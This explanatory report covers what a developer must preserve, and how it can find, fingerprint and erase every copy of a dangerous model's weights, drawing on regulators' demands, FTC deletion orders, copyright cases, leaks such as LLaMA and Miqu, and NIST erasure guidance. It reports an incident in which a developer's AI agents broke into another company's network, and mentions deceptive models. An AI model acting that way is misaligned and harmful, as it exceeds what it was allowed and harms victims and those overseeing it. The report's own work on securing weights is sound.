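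At least two groups of officials have told OpenAI to preserve material. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states asked the company to keep all potentially relevant documents, data and information. Their list of 11 categories includes everything relating to the pre-release model, although it doesn't mention weights by name. They warned that OpenAI could face sanctions if it failed to preserve this material and was later sued. A letter like this doesn't create the duty to preserve, but once the company has received it, it would find it almost impossible to claim that it didn't expect litigation. Federal criminal law was also relevant from the start, because Hugging Face reported the break-in to the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

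The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) orders OpenAI not to destroy or lose any documents that may be relevant, and to notify the office immediately if it does. For every document that no longer exists, OpenAI must identify who destroyed it, when, how and why.

Alabama's definition of a document very probably includes weights. It adopts the definitions of a writing and a recording in the Federal Rules of Evidence, which cover letters, words, numbers or their equivalent set down or recorded in any form. A file of weights is a list of recorded numbers. The subpoena also covers drafts, earlier versions and duplicates, wherever they are stored, so it seems to extend to checkpoints and to copies that OpenAI controls on a partner's computers. Read literally, it might forbid OpenAI to delete identical copies, which the *Zubulake* ruling would allow. OpenAI could ask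 Alabama or a court to narrow the demand, but it would be unwise to start deleting based on its own interpretation.

Other investigators have asked for information without publicly demanding preservation:

- Hawley's Senate subcommittee set a deadline of 1 October for answers to 16 questions and for a wide range of documents, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Hawley had told Meta to "preserve all relevant records" in an earlier inquiry, as Wccftech's *Senate Subcommittee on Counterterrorism Will Investigate Facebook Parent Meta's AI Guidelines* reports, but coverage of his OpenAI letter mentions no such instruction.
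- Representative Greg Casar told OpenAI that its reply to him was insufficient because it had not released the incident logs he asked for.
- California served a subpoena at the end of September as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).
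- The FTC sent demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The agency's standard instructions tell recipients to suspend routine destruction of relevant documents, so these demands probably do too.

After the investigations, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general has separately asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI working on frontier models without outside oversight. OpenAI therefore can't safely assume it is free to delete the research model.

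OpenAI seems to have quarantined the model instead. A commenter on a forum copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes the company as announcing on 28 July that it had "deactivated, encrypted" the model and restricted it. This evidence is second-hand, but the approach would make sense for both security and legal reasons. Encrypting the weights preserves them as long as the key survives.

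### When the law requires destruction

Regulators and courts can also order a company to delete a model, usually because the company used data it had no right to use. The FTC has done this in several settlements.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, whose photo storage app had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The company had to delete any models or algorithms it had built even partly from its users' facial data. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo paid $1.5 million over a diet app that collected information from children without their parents' consent, and had to destroy any algorithms derived from that information. In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after its system had wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters.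 Rite Aid had to delete the system's images and any models derived from them.

As proof, Everalbum and WW had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that they had carried out the deletion. Rite Aid had to do the same, and also had to tell the outside companies that had received the material to delete it and seek written confirmation. None of the orders required an independent expert to watch the deletion or search for remaining copies. The FTC could ask questions later and punish a false statement, but an executive could sincerely swear that a model was gone without knowing about a forgotten backup. A sworn statement may be adequate for a diet app, but it would be weak evidence that a company had deleted every copy of a model that could help someone build a weapon.

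Under copyright law, US courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and of articles used to make them, at the end of a case. In its complaint, the *New York Times* asks for the destruction of all of the defendants' models and training sets that incorporate its work. The newspaper thus wants OpenAI to preserve evidence now and destroy the models later. These requests are consistent, but they would be a problem for a company that was worried about storing the models until the case ended.

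Courts have not settled whether a model's weights count as a copy of the works used to train it. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorised. That month the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the training images. Both were lower-court rulings under different laws, so neither settles the question for American judges. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors in 2025 required it to destroy the pirated book files but not the models it had trained.

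Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), European data protection authorities can order companies to erase personal data they have processed unlawfully. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, advised that an authority could order a company to erase an entire model if narrower measures wouldn't work and the order was proportionate. Authorities can also enter a company's premises and examine its equipment, so they could demand stronger proof of deletion than a sworn statement. No order to erase a frontier model is on public record.

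When a duty to destroy something conflicts with a duty to preserve it, preservation usually comes first. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed for a legal claim. Anthropic's settlement required it to destroy the book files, subject to its duties to preserve evidence, and FTC orders often contain a similar exception. A developer that has to destroy a model because of its training data may therefore have to keep it for another case first.

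### A dangerous model under a legal hold

In a hypothetical case, a developer's model broke into another company's network during a test. The victim has sued, two states are investigating, and the developer wants to delete the weights because it now believes foreign state hackers could steal them from any storage it has. No statute gives it a special procedure, but it could lawfully proceed in roughly this order.

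1. Isolate and encrypt the weights immediately, and suspend every automatic deletion. This needs no permission, because it destroys nothing.
2. List all known copies and checkpoints, and calculate a hash of each file. A hash is a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file, so it can later show that a preserved copy is genuine. Senior staff should also write down why they consider storage too dangerous, preferably with an outside expert's opinion.
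3. Notify the victim and both states in confidence. The notice should explain what the developer wants to delete, what it would keep and when it needs an answer.
4. Let the other side's experts run agreed tests in the isolated facility, and record the results together with the model's instructions, tools and settings.
5. Ask the judge for an order that permits the deletion of all copies but one. The developer can file the sensitive details under seal. It also needs written consent from each state, because a judge in one case may have no power over another investigation.
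6. Place the remaining copy under the control of a neutral custodian, with the key split among several holders so that the developer can't open or destroy it alone.
7. Delete everything else, and give the court a sworn list of the copies, the method and the people who did the work.
8. Apply for permission to destroy the last copy once every legal hold has ended.

The tests have to come before the deletion, since nobody can repeat them afterwards. They also reduce the legal risk, because Rule 37(e) applies only when a party has lost information that nobody can restore or replace, and good results might replace part of what the weights could have shown. The victim may reasonably object that it doesn't yet know what to test for. In that case, the developer could propose a second round of tests on the sealed copy.

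A judge would probably welcome an agreement between the parties on what to preserve. In Apple's lawsuit over trade secrets, OpenAI agreed to make forensic images (exact copies) of 14 employees' devices, and the judge can enforce that agreement, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. He called Apple's broader request to inspect every relevant device and repository a "huge ask". Judges are used to limiting preservation and inspection to what a case needs, but they have much less experience with evidence that might be dangerous to hold.

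The closest routine comparison is the destruction of seized drugs. When US federal agencies seize tonnes of cocaine, they notify the prosecutor, keep a sample and photographs, and can then destroy the rest without waiting for trial, normally after 60 days. The comparison supports giving notice and keeping records before deleting a model. But a developer can't keep a harmless sample of a model, because a full copy would be as dangerous as the original and a tenth of the weights would be nearly useless to an expert.

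Choosing the custodian is the hardest part of the plan. Law firms and companies that store electronic evidence routinely protect confidential documents, but few, if any, could keep out the hackers the developer is worried about. If the developer's own vault is the most secure option, the custodian could leave the encrypted file there and control only the key. A government laboratory might be safer, but some governments would be tempted to use the model.

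Lawsuits also last a long time. The parties in the *New York Times* case were still having new disputes over evidence more than two and a half years after it began. The total risk of theft grows over that time, so the developer should ask the judge to review the arrangement every few months and to set earlier dates for any testimony or tests that depend on the weights.

A judge might refuse a developer's request to delete a model. The developer would then have to keep the model while it appealed, even if it still thought keeping it was unsafe. It could ask for more secure storage in the meantime, perhaps at a government site.

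An emergency would leave no time for these steps. If thieves were already copying the weights from the developer's network, staff might have only minutes to decide. They should first cut the connection, because destroying one stored copy wouldn't retrieve what the thieves had taken. If that failed and the developer deleted the weights to stop the rest from leaving, it should notify the judge and every investigator the same day, preserve all the logs and explain exactly what it did. If no court had ordered it to keep the weights, it should avoid the harshest sanctions under Rule 37(e), because it didn't intend to deprive the victim of evidence. If there was an order, it could still face contempt proceedings and would need the judge to accept that it had no reasonable alternative.

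## Finding every copy

A developer that is legally free to delete a model still has to find every copy of it. Routine work on the model creates most of the copies, and some are on other organisations' computers.

### Copies inside the company

Training software splits a large model across a group of processors and runs many such groups at once, each with a full copy of the weights and different data. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with a model of 256 billion weights on 16,384 processors. Each copy occupied 128 processors, so the cluster should have held 128 copies at once. These copies are in processor memory and disappear when the power goes off.

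Developers commonly save a checkpoint to remote storage every 30 minutes or every 100 training steps, according to Wan and colleagues, while *BitSnap* (2025) puts the usual interval at a few hundred steps. Meta spent 54 days training its 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model. Saving a checkpoint every 30 minutes for that long would produce 2,592 checkpoints.

Each checkpoint is much larger than the model itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 840 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights, or 12 bytes per weight. Four bytes store the weight, and the other eight store two running averages that the training software uses to calculate how far to move it next. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives 980 gigabytes for a model of the same size. The extra 140 gigabytes is exactly the size of a second, less precise copy of the weights,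 so this figure probably includes one. At 12 bytes per weight, 2,592 checkpoints of the largest Llama 3 model would fill about 12,600 terabytes. Developers therefore discard most checkpoints as they go, but a company that kept one in fifty would still have about 50 to find.

The running averages are part of the optimizer state, which makes up most of a checkpoint, according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026). Someone who only wants to run the model can delete the averages, which shrinks the checkpoint from 840 gigabytes to 280, or to 140 if they also round each weight to two bytes. A researcher who copies a checkpoint for an experiment may well do this, and the copy will then differ from the original in size and format.

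Some checkpoints are stored in pieces. ByteDance's system saves the model after every training step and backs up each machine's share on other machines. When a machine seems faulty, the system removes it from the job, sometimes along with healthy neighbours. Any part of the model on a removed machine's disk may leave the building when the machine is sent for repair. *LayerCheck* (2026) describes checkpoints that each contain only a few of the model's layers, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists incremental checkpoints of 5 to 20 gigabytes that record only what has changed. A search for very large files would miss these partial checkpoints, but someone with enough of them could assemble the whole model.

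After training, engineers convert the weights to a format suited to serving customers, often compress them, and copy them to inference servers, the machines that run the model. A server loads the weights into memory and usually keeps a copy on its own disk so that it can restart quickly. Many storage systems also take automatic snapshots, which can preserve a file after staff have deleted it. Developers generally don't publish how many copies they have.

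The table shows where each kind of copy is likely to be and whether staff could find it by searching for the finished model's hash, a short number that identifies a file's exact contents.

| Copy | Where to look | Would the hash match? |
|---|---|---|
| Training replicas | Processor memory | No, they aren't files |
| Checkpoints | Remote storage and training machines' disks | No, the weights differ |
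| Serving copies | Inference servers' disks and memory | Only if nobody converted the format |
| Backups and snapshots | Storage systems, often at a second site | Yes, once someone has unpacked and decrypted them |
| Researchers' copies | Shared folders and workstations | Only if nobody converted the format |
| Compressed versions | Inference servers and test machines | No |
| Fine-tuned versions | Product teams' storage and customers' cloud accounts | No |

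### Copies on partners' computers

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* says that after a developer delivers a model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software in an account that Amazon staff own and run. The copy presumably includes the weights, since the service couldn't run the model without them. Bedrock has one such account per developer in every region where it operates, so a model on sale in 20 regions could be in 20 accounts. Developers can't access these accounts, which keeps customers' conversations private from them but also means that a developer who asks for a deletion can't check that it was done.

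Anthropic has more control over the copies it uses to serve customers through Microsoft. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates both services that customers can choose between, one on Microsoft's Azure and the other on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models are on Azure, so the more restricted Mythos models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic could presumably delete its files on Azure without asking Microsoft, but it would depend on Microsoft to clear any disk backups.

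Customers create further versions that the original developer may not know about. AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026) describes how a customer who has customised a model on Bedrock can share it with another account and copy it to other regions. According to AWS, the customer can also encrypt a custom model with a key they manage. AWS or the customer would have to delete these versions.

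Copies on government networks are probably the hardest to recall. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026, quoted in van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*) describes how an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed guards, brought the weights of the o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that researchers from several nuclear weapons laboratories share. OpenAI presumably knows where it delivered the weights, but it can't freely search a classified network for later copies.

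*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has also deployed models on classified networks and at national laboratories, and has supplied custom models to national security customers. Two months later, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for its technology and no visibility into it once the Pentagon had deployed it (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). Newsday reports that the filing was part of Anthropic's challenge to the government's attempt to label it a supply chain risk. Anthropic therefore had a motive to stress its lack of control, but the claim is plausible for any network that a developer can't reach. If Anthropic decided that one of these models was too dangerous to keep, it could ask the Pentagon to delete it but couldn't do so itself.

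Some companies also sell models for customers to run in their own data centres. Google offers its Gemini models this way, including for sites with no internet connection. Outside evaluators are less likely to hold copies, because they usually test a model on the developer's servers without receiving the weights.

Most of the contracts that would determine what a developer can demand are confidential. No public document appears to establish whether a developer can order AWS, Microsoft or the Pentagon to delete a model, how quickly they would have to comply, or whether the order would cover backups and customised versions. A partner may also have its own rights to a model. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models until 2032 under terms the companies announced in October 2025, so OpenAI may need Microsoft's agreement to withdraw one. A developer should settle these terms before it delivers any weights,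 while it can still refuse.

### Building an inventory

An asset register is easiest to build while the copies are being made. The developer keeps an entry for each set of weights, recording its hash, location, owner and the model it came from. Every tool that saves, converts or compresses weights adds an entry automatically. Eleven of the twelve policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) include measures to secure model weights. Securing weights requires knowing where the copies are, so most large developers should already have at least a partial register, though none appears to have published one.

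Before deleting a model, the developer should check the register against other evidence. Staff can calculate the hash of every large file in the company's storage and look for matches with the model's files. Access logs identify the accounts that opened the weights, and the company can ask the account holders what they did with them. Invoices from cloud providers may reveal storage that nobody registered. Network records show how much data one machine sent to another. A one-terabyte transfer to an outside address should stand out, but one inside a training cluster wouldn't, because the cluster may save several terabytes every half hour.

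These records are all incomplete. A register leaves out whatever people did without the approved tools. A log shows that an engineer opened a file, but it may not show that she later copied it to a portable drive. If the company keeps network records for 90 days, they contain nothing about a checkpoint someone took a year ago. Barnett raises the same problem for governments that start monitoring a developer only after it has trained a dangerous model, since copies of the weights may already be elsewhere.

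### Recognising an altered copy

Searching for a file's hash finds only exact copies, so it misses weights that someone has compressed, fine-tuned or split across two files. The developer can do slightly better by hashing each table of weights separately. This still works if someone repackages the tables, but not if they change the numbers in them.

Model fingerprinting is meant to identify a model even after it has been modified. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the main modifications a fingerprint has to survive as fine-tuning, compression by rounding, pruning (removing parts of the network) and merging (combining the weights of several models). One approach compares two models' weights directly, but it works poorly after heavy retraining or pruning. Another runs the same prompts through both models and compares their internal activity, but this can make unrelated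 models look alike.

In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated false matches between separately trained models. Each layer of a language model receives a list of thousands of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes on an altered version. Several fingerprinting methods use a standard score to compare hidden states. With 200 prompts and 8,192 numbers in each hidden state, two sets of random numbers scored 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match. A corrected formula reduced this to 0.001. Even with the correction, seven separately trained models had an average score of 0.69, probably because models trained on similar text learn to represent it in similar ways.

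The method that Tang and colleagues propose, TrFP, measures how far each layer moves the hidden state. If h is the hidden state that enters a layer and h′ the one that leaves it, the main measure is

ρ = |h′ − h| / |h|,

where the bars mean the length of the list treated as an arrow in space. If h has a length of 50 and the layer shifts it by 10, ρ is 0.2. TrFP also records how ρ changes between neighbouring layers and how far the hidden state has moved since the start. It takes these measurements on 200 secret prompts, removes what the prompts have in common, and compares the patterns from the two models. A thief can rearrange a model's weights so that it works exactly as before but its files look different. This doesn't fool TrFP, because rearranging the numbers in a hidden state doesn't change its length.

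In tests on 56 models from seven families, the TrFP method correctly classified all 98 related and all 672 unrelated pairs. Two methods based on the weights made no false matches but missed about 6 and 8 per cent of the related pairs. One method based on hidden states labelled every pair as related.

These results are promising, but Tang and colleagues tested their own method, and their largest model had 14 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. The method identified all 98 related pairs, but its true miss rate could still be about 3 per cent. For deletion, missing a copy is worse than a false match, because staff can examine a false match and dismiss it.

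TrFP can't search for files. Someone has to find a suspicious file, decrypt it, run it and read its hidden states. That is practical inside the developer's own storage but not for a model that a stranger offers over the internet. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) addresses this harder case, where the investigator can only send prompts to the suspect model and read its answers. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) relies on the internal patterns that accompany a model's refusals. These patterns survive compression, fine-tuning and merging. According to the paper, however, they are vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training, which is a serious weakness because a thief is likely to remove the refusals early on.

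A TrFP fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 megabytes, far too little to reconstruct a large model. The developer can therefore keep the fingerprint and the secret prompts after deleting the weights, and use them to identify a copy that turns up years later. The developer has to make the fingerprint before deleting the weights, because making it requires the model.

### The chance of missing a copy

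Suppose 200 copies of a model exist, and the developer has a 99.5 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds them all is

0.995<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.37,

or about 37 per cent. The search will probably fail, and it will miss one copy on average. To have a 99 per cent chance of finding all 200, the developer would need to find each copy with a probability of about 99.995 per cent. Keeping fewer copies is more practical. With 20 copies and the original 99.5 per cent, the chance of finding them all is already about 90 per cent.

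In practice, copies that are stored together tend to be overlooked together. Suppose the 200 copies are spread evenly over ten storage systems. The developer has a 0.5 per cent chance of forgetting each system, but finds every copy on the systems it remembers. It now has a 95 per cent chance of finding all 200 copies (0.995<sup>10</sup>). The average number of missed copies is still one, but forgetting one system means missing 20.

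Correlated misses make a second search much less useful. If misses were independent, a second search of the same quality would raise the chance of finding every copy from 37 to about 99.5 per cent. But if the developer has left a whole system out of its register, searching the register again won't find the copies on that system. The second search should use different evidence, such as invoices or a physical inspection of the machine rooms, and different people should carry it out.

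The average chance of finding a copy can also be high even when a few copies are hard to find. If the developer is certain to find 195 copies but has only an 80 per cent chance of finding each of five others on private laptops, the average is 99.5 per cent, but the chance of finding all 200 is about 33 per cent. More work on the company's main storage won't improve that chance.

The developer can estimate the total number of copies with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the register lists 180 copies, an independent scan finds 150, and 140 of these are in both. The scan therefore found 140 of the 180 registered copies, or 78 per cent. If it also found 78 per cent of all copies, the total is 150 × 180 / 140, or about 193. The register and the scan together account for 190, so about three copies are probably still missing. The estimate will be too low if some copies are hard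 to find by either method, as a disk in a drawer would be. The smallpox vials found in Maryland in 2014 had been missed for decades in much the same way. Even if the estimate matches the number of copies found, it therefore doesn't confirm that the search is complete.

### Releases that developers couldn't recall

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link on the internet forum 4chan to download the files through BitTorrent, a system in which each downloader passes pieces of a file on to others. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but no website controlled the BitTorrent copies. Within weeks, programmers had compressed LLaMA to run on laptops, and others had fine-tuned it. Meta's list of approved applicants was little help once the files had spread beyond them. Barnett suggests that authorities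 might be able to stop a leak that has reached only a small group, but thinks it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody in the group had made further copies.

A partner's employee can also leak a model. In January 2024 an anonymous user published a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, said an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. A search for the hash of the uncompressed original would not have found the leaked copy. Mensch also said the copy had a watermark, a hidden mark of ownership. A developer that gives each partner's copy a different watermark can identify which partner leaked it, but by then it is too late to recall the model.

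Three months later, a Microsoft research team published WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day. The researchers said they had forgotten to run the toxicity test that Microsoft required before a release. People had already downloaded the weights and soon uploaded them elsewhere. The licence allowed anyone to redistribute the models, so Microsoft had little legal basis for demanding them back.

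No comparable leak of a leading closed model appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026, although a company might not detect or announce one. The three cases are strong evidence that a developer can't recall weights once the public can download them. They are much weaker evidence about copies that never leave a company and its partners, because a successful internal recall wouldn't make the news.

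### Which related models to delete

Finding a related model doesn't settle whether the developer should delete it. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* counts a model as derived from another if someone made it by further training or compressing that model, rather than training a new one from scratch. This definition is a sensible starting point, because a derived model usually keeps most of what the original learned. But a derived model can be harmless, and a model that shares no weights with the original can be just as dangerous.

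The developer should therefore delete derived models by default and keep one only if tests show that it lacks the dangerous ability and that brief retraining doesn't restore the ability.

| Related model | What to do |
|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Delete it |
| Fine-tuned or merged model | Delete it unless it passes the tests, including after retraining |
| Pruned model | Test it, since it may have lost the ability along with the parts removed |
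| Earlier checkpoint | Delete it unless tests show that it comes from well before the danger appeared |
| Model distilled from scratch | Delete it if it has the same dangerous ability |

Fine-tuned models that refuse dangerous requests should be deleted along with the others, because a thief can remove the refusals. Some fine-tuned versions exist only as adapters, small files of changes used with the original weights. An adapter is of little use once the original is gone, but the developer also has to look for full models that already have an adapter merged into them.

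The developer loses the most when the dangerous ability comes from the first stage of training, because it then has to delete the base model and probably every other product built on it. If the fault arose later, as may have happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, the developer can keep the base model.

Distilled models are harder to classify because they may have two ancestors. In March 2023 Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. Alpaca contained LLaMA's weights in slightly altered form, so a decision to delete LLaMA should also have covered Alpaca. If OpenAI had deleted its model for safety reasons, only tests could have shown whether Alpaca was dangerous in the same way, because Alpaca had none of that model's weights. Fingerprinting would probably miss Alpaca's link to the OpenAI model. Tang and colleagues counted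 distilled models as relatives of the family they were grouped with, presumably because those models had started from that family's weights.

If the original model was dangerous because of its behaviour, testing models trained on its outputs may not be enough. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and their colleagues reported that a model could pass on a preference, such as a liking for owls, to another model through training data that consisted only of numbers. The effect appeared when both models started from the same base, but generally not when their bases differed. If the original model was deceptive, the developer should at least quarantine any model that it trained from the same base on the original's outputs, even if that model passes every test.

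A developer can't delete models that other companies have distilled from its own. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained on outputs from its models, but OpenAI had no means of removing whatever DeepSeek's models had learned. Unless it is legally required to keep them, a developer can still delete its own stored collections of the dangerous model's answers, which someone could use to train another imitation.

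A developer could lose several products under a broad rule, so managers have a reason to interpret the rule narrowly once they know which models would be deleted. The developer should therefore write the rule into its safety policy in advance and have someone outside the product teams decide on exceptions.

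## Erasing the files so they cannot be recovered

Once a developer has found the copies of a model and checked that no legal hold covers them, it has to erase each copy so that nobody can recover it. An ordinary delete command doesn't make a copy unrecoverable. Which methods work depends on the type of storage, and a developer can't physically reach the disks in a cloud provider's data centre.

### What a delete command leaves behind

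A computer keeps an index of where each file is on a disk. When someone deletes a file, the computer usually just removes the index entry and marks the space as free, so deleting a 1-terabyte file can take less than a second. The weights stay on the disk until the computer writes other data over them, which may not happen for months if there is plenty of free space. Until then, anyone with the disk and ordinary recovery software has a good chance of restoring the file.

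The main US guide to erasing storage devices is SP 800-88, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, its first revision since 2014, describe three levels of sanitization, which means treating a device so that nobody can feasibly recover its data. NIST issued the draft in July 2025 and the final version in September. The draft defines the levels as follows:

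- Clearing replaces the data in every location that a user can normally reach. It protects against someone who reads the device through its ordinary connection.
- Purging makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory methods, but may leave the device usable.
- Destroying gives the same protection as purging, and the device can never store data again.

Clearing is inadequate for a dangerous model, because states are among the likeliest thieves and Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that a state has access to such laboratories. On common types of storage, the levels work roughly like this:

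| Level | Hard disk | Flash drive | Magnetic tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrite everything the computer can address | Overwrite or reset the drive, which may leave old data in spare cells | Overwrite the whole length of the tape |
| Purge | Use the drive's own sanitize command, destroy the encryption key, or degauss | Use the drive's own command to erase every block or destroy the encryption key | Destroy the encryption key, or degauss |
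| Destroy | Melt, burn or disintegrate | Melt, burn or disintegrate | Burn |

Hard disks and tapes store data as patterns of magnetism, and degaussing erases the patterns with a strong magnetic field. Degaussing has become less dependable because some newer disks use materials that existing degaussers may be too weak to erase. A degausser can also break a disk without erasing it, so a disk that no longer works may still contain the weights.

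If someone records a short file at the start of a tape, the older data beyond it stay on the tape. The drive won't read them, because it normally stops reading at the end of the latest recording.

Some traditional methods now offer little protection. Organisations used to overwrite disks as many as 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because the extra passes achieve very little. They also advise using shredding and pulverising only for the least sensitive data, since modern devices are so dense and hard that these techniques may not work. Shooting a hole through a drive may leave most of it readable in a laboratory.

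### Why flash drives resist overwriting

Most fast storage in a data centre uses flash memory, which stores data as electric charge. A flash drive writes data in small units called pages but can erase only whole blocks of pages. Most of the chips that researchers tested in 2011 had 64 to 256 pages per block. Writing can change a 1 to a 0 but not back again, so the drive can't write new data directly over an old page. Instead, its controller, a small built-in computer, writes the new version to an empty page elsewhere and updates a map of where the data is stored. The old version stays in the chip until the controller erases the block containing it.

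Flash cells also wear out after a limited number of erasures, so the controller spreads writes over the whole drive, including spare blocks that the user can't address. In an example from Chandramouli and Hibbard, a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of flash offers the user only 900. Software that overwrites all 900 gigabytes may miss old data in the rest.

For their 2011 paper *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, Wei, Grupp and colleagues filled drives with a recognisable pattern, applied an erasure method, took the drives apart and read the chips directly. Their equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they thought a simpler version would cost as little as $200. The drives they tested had between 6 and 25 per cent more flash than advertised. After saving 1,000 small files on one drive, they found up to 16 leftover copies of some files.

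| Method | What Wei and colleagues found on flash |
|---|---|
| Ordinary delete | They recovered between 4 and 91 per cent of the data from solid-state drives |
| Overwriting one file | No method worked every time, and one left up to 76 per cent |
| Overwriting the free space 100 times | They recovered 79 to 87 per cent from a solid-state drive |
| Overwriting the whole drive | Two passes were usually enough, but one drive kept about 1 per cent after 20 passes |
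| The drive's own erase command | It worked reliably on four of the seven drives they could check |
| Degaussing | All the data survived on all seven chips |

Of the three drives that failed to carry out the erase command, one reported success even though all its data were intact. A user who trusted that report could have sold the drive with all of a model's weights still on it.

These percentages describe drives that are now 15 years old, so they are poor estimates for current ones. But flash still works the same way. Chandramouli and Hibbard still warn that overwriting can miss spare cells, and they also say that users of built-in commands have to trust the manufacturer to have implemented them properly.

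A leftover fragment is less dangerous for a model than for a password, because someone with 4 per cent of the weights can't run the model. But fragments from different drives could be combined. Suppose 50 drives each held an identical copy, and each retained a random 4 per cent after erasure. Together they would contain about 1 − 0.96<sup>50</sup>, or 87 per cent, of the model. This is an unlikely way to steal a model, since a thief would need all 50 drives and would have to work out where each fragment belonged, but it is still a reason to erase every drive to the same standard.

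NIST no longer gives detailed instructions for each device and refers readers to IEEE 2883, a standard from the engineering body IEEE. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, 2026) notes that the main technical specification for modern flash drives also relies on IEEE 2883 for purging. A developer should run the drives' sanitize command and check for errors. It can then melt or burn the drives, because a few dozen of them cost very little compared with a frontier model.

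### Destroying the key instead of the data

Cryptographic erasure makes the data unreadable without removing them. The developer encrypts the weights from the start and later destroys the key. It would work like this:

1. Before training begins, a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, generates a random master key.
2. Whenever the training software saves a checkpoint, it encrypts the file with a new data key. The module encrypts the data key with the master key, and the software stores the encrypted data key beside the file.
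3. To load the model, a server sends the encrypted data key to the module. The module checks that the server has permission and returns the readable data key. The server then decrypts the weights into its memory.
4. To erase the model, staff shut down every machine that has the weights or a data key in memory. They then command the module to overwrite the master key, and they destroy every backup of it.
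5. The encrypted files remain, but nobody can decrypt the data keys, so nobody can read the weights.

Chandramouli and Hibbard count erasing the encryption key as a way to purge a device, and say it typically takes a fraction of a second. The developer has to erase a 32-byte key instead of hundreds of terabytes of checkpoints. This also makes encrypted copies that the developer never found, such as a forgotten backup, unreadable if their data keys depend on the same master key. Overwriting can't destroy copies that the developer hasn't found.

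If the encryption is sound, guessing the key is hopeless. A 256-bit key has about 1.2 × 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. A computer that tried a billion billion every second would need about 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> years to try them all.

Cryptographic erasure is most likely to fail because an unencrypted copy of the weights exists. An engineer may have saved the weights to a workstation without encryption, or the company may have turned encryption on halfway through training. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on cryptographic erasure if a device held sensitive data before encryption was turned on, or if nobody knows whether it did.

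A surviving backup of the key also defeats the method. Companies have good reason to back up their keys, since losing one by accident could cost them a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The backups may be automatic. AWS lets customers keep keys in a cluster of dedicated hardware modules, but deleting a key there doesn't remove it from the cluster's backups. The customer has to find and delete every backup that might contain it. If the developer has split the key among five holders so that any three can reconstruct it, at least three of them have to destroy their shares.

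Encryption doesn't protect the weights while the model is running, because the processors need them in readable form. Processor memory doesn't always lose its contents as soon as the power goes off. Wei and colleagues cite "cold boot" attacks, in which researchers recovered data from memory chips after switching the computer off. After a crash, some systems also save the contents of memory to a disk, where they can last longer and may be unencrypted, so staff should search for crash files as well as shut the machines down.

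A key is also only as strong as the method that generated it. Suppose a faulty random number generator can produce only 2<sup>40</sup> different keys, or about 1.1 trillion. The keys would still be 256 bits long and look random, but a computer testing a billion per second would try them all in about 18 minutes. Encrypting too much data with one key also weakens the encryption. According to Chandramouli and colleagues, the 2025 version of the encryption standard for most self-encrypting drives recommends a limit of 1 tebibyte, or about 1.1 terabytes, per key. A large drive that keeps to this limit needs several keys, and its sanitize command has to destroy them all.

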